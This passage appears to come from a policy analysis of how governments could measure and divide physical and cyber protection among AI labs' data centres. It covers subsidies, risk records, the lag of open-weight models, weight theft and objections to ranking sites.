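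Take the earlier example of a firm that would choose to spend 10.8 million on a site where society would be best off with 45 million. A government could close the gap in several ways (all figures in millions):

| Policy | Firm pays | Taxpayers pay | Firm's spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 0 | 26.6 |
| Rule requiring 45 | 45 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Refund of 90% of spending above 10.8 | 14.2 | 30.8 | 19.2 |
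| Grant of 24 for reaching 45 | 21 | 24 | 26.0 |

The last three policies provide the same protection and cut society's expected loss from 158 million to 50 million, but they differ in who pays. The refund leaves the firm better off than if the government had done nothing, even though the firm is protecting its own property. The grant is cheaper for taxpayers, but the government could set it at 24 only if it knew how the firm's losses fall as spending rises, and the firm has an incentive to exaggerate what it needs. A rule costs taxpayers only the cost of enforcement, though a firm that can't recover its own costs may move the work to a country without such a rule.

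Public money is easier to justify for things that a firm can't buy or that the whole industry can use. Firms can't buy intelligence about foreign spies, tests by government hackers or defence against missiles. The whole industry could use research into tamper-resistant hardware, which Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to fund through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The case is weaker for fences, guards and ordinary network security, because any large developer can buy them. If the government does help pay for them, it could at least require the owner to let inspectors test the site and compare the results with those from other companies.

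## What would have to be measured to divide protection among AI labs?

Inspectors can compare two companies' sites only if somebody keeps the same records on both, and no public scheme for AI sites defines such a record. One that could guide spending would need at least these measurements:

| Measurement | Who has the data | Available now? | Likely error | When to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Owners; public trackers | Yes, for the largest | Small sites and offices missing | A site opens, closes or changes use |
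| Copies of weights | Developers; their cloud providers | Only privately | Forgotten copies | Someone makes, moves or deletes a copy |
| Consequence | Developers, suppliers and customers | In part | Perhaps tenfold for theft, less for outages | A model finishes training; rivals catch up |
| Threat | Intelligence agencies; firms' security teams | In pieces | Large, because some attempts go unnoticed | An incident, a war, or an upgrade at a similar site |
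| Tested vulnerability | Owners and the testers they hire | For some sites, privately | Large for the strongest attackers | New attack tools; changes to the site |
| Risk removed per unit spent | Probably nobody | Hardly at all | Unknown | After each upgrade |

The errors in the table are rough judgements, since nobody has checked such estimates for AI sites against later events.

### Where the sites and the weights are

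Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has already built part of the inventory, a database that tracks large AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company announcements. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 13 large US sites in the database at its launch held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide. Most of the rest was presumably at smaller sites or abroad. Epoch AI last updated the database on 23 November 2026, according to its *AI data centers*.

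Satellite images can show a building and its cooling equipment, but not the chips inside. Epoch AI therefore uses models to estimate each site's power capacity, computing capacity and cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends the images as an independent check on permits and companies' own publications, which aren't reliable enough alone.

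None of these sources shows where the weights are. The developer should know, but may have lost track of a checkpoint on a rented server. The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues) would make copies easier to follow by requiring developers to use encrypted physical media for any transfer between secure enclaves that exceeds the limit on outgoing data. Somebody would have to carry a drive from one building to another, which is much easier to log than a file transfer.

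Keeping separate lists of models and sites would help. An official would record, beside each model, the loss if it were stolen and every site that holds a copy. The official could then find the weakest of those sites without counting the same loss at each one.

### Theft, sabotage and outages

Theft, sabotage and outages need separate consequence figures, because the data come from different people. The figure for theft depends mainly on what a thief could do with the model. Developers test this themselves, and the government may learn it too. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that the June executive order asks developers for access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber skills determines which models the order covers. An official could use the test results to raise a site's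 theft score before the release.

Outsiders can't tell how often this will happen. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), the administration had not published its framework by mid-October, so nobody outside knew which models it covered. A developer may also use a model internally for months before release, or never release it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a laboratory close to automating AI research, where the best models would be worth more for the firm's own research than for sale. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argues for protecting unreleased models. The end of training, or the first internal use if that comes earlier, should therefore trigger a new theft score.

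The loss from sabotage depends largely on how long the chips would take to replace, which the owner and its suppliers can estimate. For outages, customers' backup arrangements may matter more than the building. A Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre owned by the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September 2026. Only about one customer in 20 was affected, according to an article by Chris Stokel-Walker in *Scientific American*, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. An official who scored the building by its number of customers would have overestimated the loss of service about 20-fold.

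### How often attackers try

A record should estimate threat separately for criminals, insiders, foreign intelligence services and enemy armed forces. Intelligence agencies may know what an attacker wants, while firms see the attempted attacks. IAPS recommends that AI companies report incidents and near misses to governments and receive declassified intelligence in return.

Sharing records could make the estimates much more precise. Suppose a laboratory has noticed one serious attempt in two years. The true rate could plausibly be anything from 0.03 to 2.4 attempts a year (a 90% range, if attempts are independent). If ten similar laboratories pool their records and find ten attempts in 20 laboratory-years, the range narrows to about 0.3 to 0.85. Pooling doesn't help with attempts that nobody noticed, and it can mislead if attackers target some of the ten more than others.

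Fear of lawsuits is one obstacle to sharing information about cyber threats. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the liability protections in a 2015 law with encouraging companies to share it. CSIS also warns that attackers turn to less protected partners as well-protected laboratories become harder to break into. A security upgrade at one site should therefore prompt a new threat estimate for any partner that holds the same data.

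Wars should trigger one too. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted by Stokel-Walker, doubts that anyone foresaw drone strikes as a risk to service before 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* treats the October strikes as a warning for AI everywhere. That is fair about vulnerability, since most data centres are large, fixed buildings with no air defences. But the strikes are weaker evidence about threat in countries at peace, where an analyst should first ask which enemies have suitable drones and a reason to use them.

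### Vulnerability and what the next million buys

A new AI model can make an owner's test results out of date even if nothing at the site changes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. A release that makes attacks this cheap is a good reason to test sites again.

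One new model can change more than one column of the record. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Anthropic's Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. Such a release raises the consequence of theft at every site that holds the weights. It later raises vulnerability elsewhere if attackers get a similar model.

Risk removed per unit spent is the hardest measurement to obtain. A firm knows what a new monitoring system cost, but it would have to test the site before and after installation to learn how much risk the system removed. If the system halves the chance that a test attack succeeds, from 0.5 to 0.25, and the firm pays for ten independent tests before and ten after, there is still about a 17% chance that the second set will show no improvement. Firms could reduce this error by pooling their tests of the same product, but they would have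 to tell rivals, or at least a shared assessor, how often the attacks succeeded.

Some physical upgrades should be easier to evaluate. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute suggests screens around generators and ventilation units, and nets that hinder aerial reconnaissance. An engineer can test a screen by flying a drone into it, but can't test as realistically whether better pay would stop an employee from taking a bribe. The estimate also has to account for the law. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law generally forbids owners to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, so the most effective defence may be one that a firm can't legally use.

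### A sample record

Take an invented laboratory, R, that trains its models at a single data centre. Part of its record might look like this, with losses to society and all money in millions:

| | Theft by a state-backed group | Drone attack on the chips | Attack on the power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 0.2–0.6 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.3–0.7 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.2–0.4 |
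| Loss if it succeeds | 500–2,000 | 1,000–3,000 | 50–150 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **30–840** | **2–75** | **0.5–6** |
| Yearly cost of the best upgrade | 15–25 | 5–10 | 1–2 |
| Share of the risk it removes | 25–50% | 20–60% | 50–80% |
| **Risk removed per million spent** | **0.3–28** | **0.04–9** | **0.13–4.8** |

The lowest expected loss from theft is the product of the three lowest figures, 0.2 × 0.3 × 500 = 30. The highest is 0.6 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 840. The true value is probably well inside that range, because either end requires all three figures to be at the same extreme. Even so, the last row isn't enough to decide which upgrade R should buy first.

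Suppose a government compares R with a second laboratory, U, where a theft attempt has a 0.1 to 0.25 chance of success. If both face the same threat and hold equally dangerous weights, U's expected loss from theft is between 10 and 300 million. R has the higher risk even though its range overlaps with U's. The likelihood of an attempt and the cost of a theft are unknown but the same for both laboratories, and the lowest estimate of R's vulnerability is above the highest estimate of U's. An official who saw only the two ranges of expected loss would wrongly conclude that the order was uncertain.

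The order does become uncertain if the threat is still the same at both laboratories but a theft at U would do two to four times as much damage as one at R. R could be anywhere from 1.2 times (0.3 ÷ 0.25) to seven times (0.7 ÷ 0.1) as vulnerable as U, so either laboratory could have the higher risk. If more tests narrowed an attack's chance of success to 0.6–0.7 at R and 0.1–0.14 at U, R would come first again, because 0.6 is more than four times 0.14.

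If the official cannot afford those tests, or the tests do not narrow the ranges enough, recording R and U as tied is better than inventing an order. The official can then choose between them on other grounds, such as which upgrade would be ready sooner, or divide the money. If the same thief would accept either model, the levelling rule is also a reason not to spend all the money on R or U alone.

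### Models change faster than buildings

A new model can change the consequences of a theft within weeks, but a secure building takes years to construct. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for very large AI sites. If a data centre takes three years to build and its owner trains a better model every four months, nine new models will appear before it opens. A score based on the current model is therefore a poor guide to the attacks the building should be able to withstand.

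The owner can instead score the building for its future role. A site that will train the firm's most capable models needs strong protection whichever models those turn out to be, while a site that will only serve older models may not. Before construction starts, the owner also has to decide which threats to guard against, because the facility rules in the draft SL5 standard depend on whether the aim is to prevent only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research.

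Security usually costs more to add later, so it can be worth paying for protection that a site may never need. Suppose shielded walls cost 20 million during construction and 100 million afterwards. If the owner would certainly add them once they were needed, building them now is cheaper on average when the chance of needing them is above 20%. The true break-even point is lower, because the site would be exposed while builders added the walls.

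Some protection is quicker to put in place. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 security controls against 31 kinds of attack that organised criminals and insiders could feasibly carry out. RAND expects a firm could introduce them within six to 12 months. A developer can respond even faster by refusing to copy a dangerous new model to a poorly secured site. When a model's theft score jumps, the first step should be to check which existing sites are secure enough to hold it. The construction plan should change only if the jump is likely to last.

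### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights become less valuable to a thief as similar models become legally available. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score increased the lag to six months.

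Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't include models that the leading laboratories haven't released, which are sometimes their best.

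The lag also depends on the skill. In October Epoch put it at six to seven months for cyber capability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten. An official worried about cyber attacks should use these figures, but they may be a poor guide to the lag in other areas, such as biological research.

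To see what the lag does to the value of a theft, suppose that a thief gains 50 million for every month in which the stolen model is better than anything available for download:

| When the thief takes the weights | Gain with a four-month lag | Gain with an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 350 million | 550 million |
| On the day of release | 200 million | 400 million |
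| Three months after release | 50 million | 250 million |

These figures are for one theft. A thief who keeps access to the site can take each new model as it appears, and would gain 50 million every month, or 600 million a year, however quickly each model lost value. A secure building protects every model its owner will keep there, so it can be worth much more than the weights inside it today.

The thief's gain may also be a small part of the loss to society. AISI describes the gap in cyber skills as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before the same skills spread without safeguards. A thief who published stolen weights would end that period at once, and nobody could recall the copies. Algorithmic insights may stay useful longer than the model they came from. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed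 to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Theft could save a rival years of this work, and the weights can reveal some of the methods.

A short lag isn't good evidence that theft does little harm, because theft could be one reason the lag is short. Rivals can also catch up by "distillation", which means training a model on another model's answers. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside knows how much of the Chinese model Kimi K3 came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas. If theft or distillation explains part of the catching up, better protection would lengthen the lag.

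Chip shortages make the value of a theft harder to estimate. According to leaked comments reported by Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Stolen weights would save a firm in that position the training, but it would still have fewer chips to run the model for customers. The shortage would matter less to a criminal who needs to run only a few copies.

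The lag still helps decide when to stop protecting old weights. Once people can download a model that is at least as capable in every dangerous skill, the owner can lower the old model's theft score and spend the money elsewhere, unless the old weights would reveal valuable methods. The site's sabotage and outage scores should stay the same, because a fire does as much damage whether or not a comparable model is available.

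### Objections to ranking AI labs

**Attackers could use a ranked list to choose their targets.** The locations of the largest sites are already public. Besides Epoch's database, the research firm SemiAnalysis has a commercial one that covers 5,000 data centres worldwide, using property records, permits and data on power use, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026). But an attacker can't learn from these which site holds the weights or which defences failed their last test. Officials should therefore keep those details separate from the public inventory and use code numbers in place of site names. Some risk would remain, because whoever assigns the money must at some point connect the two, and a thief who stole the combined file would learn the weak points of the whole industry. That file needs protection at least as strong as that of the best-protected site in it.

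Public help would probably favour the largest firms if officials ranked sites by total risk, since those firms tend to hold the most valuable models. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility and not as a private business decision. Even if that is right, officials should count only the risk that public money removes beyond what the firm would have removed anyway. Suppose 10 million would remove 40 million of expected loss at a large firm that was already going to buy the upgrade, or 15 million of expected loss at a small firm that couldn't afford it. The money should go to the small firm. Under this rule, a large firm may postpone its own spending in the hope of a subsidy, but requiring every firm to pay for basic protection first would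 limit the problem.

A firm that expects a penalty for a weak site has a reason to hide its faults, and one that expects a grant has a reason to exaggerate them. IAPS hopes that having to report incidents would push firms to improve their security to protect their reputations, but the same concern could equally lead a firm to keep quiet. Random inspections can make hiding faults unprofitable if the penalty is large enough. If hiding a fault saves a firm 5 million and inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it, the penalty has to be above 25 million. Firms that report near misses promptly should not be penalised for them. Exaggeration is harder to deal with, because a firm can leave a real fault unrepaired until someone else pays to fix it. This is another reason to limit public money to things that firms can't buy for themselves.

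Laboratories that don't want to share data with rivals could each report to a single assessor, who would give the government a range for each site and give each firm only its own results. Some laboratory staff have already shared their expertise. Thiergart and colleagues thank the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic for contributing to the SL5 draft, though this doesn't mean that either endorses all of it. Handing over test results is much riskier than helping to write a standard, and firms would have to trust the assessor. They might refuse unless a law or a contract required them to report.

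The most serious objection is that a common minimum standard might do better. An official could ask every frontier developer to adopt RAND's SL3 controls without filling in most of the record. If several laboratories hold equally dangerous weights, a minimum standard would also direct spending to the weakest, roughly as levelling would. And because there are far fewer frontier developers than chemical plants, there is less to lose by asking all of them for the same protection.

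The cost could still be too high for small developers. *Cost-Benefit Approach to Optimizing Security Precaution Adoption*, a study of security in US military supply chains, criticises a similar policy. The Pentagon requires its suppliers, including the small and medium-sized businesses that received a quarter of its prime contracts in 2023, to adopt every control on its list. A government could limit the burden on small developers by applying the SL3 rule only to firms whose models pass a capability threshold.

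A standard also can't divide things that are in short supply. If government hackers can test only four sites a year, someone has to decide which four, and the same goes for air defences and for officials who can vet staff. Ranking would be most useful for these decisions, and even rough ranges may be enough. An official who has to pick four sites out of 20 doesn't need to know which is 11th or 12th. If three sites are clearly in the top four and five others are tied for fourth, the official could test the three and draw lots among the five for the remaining test.
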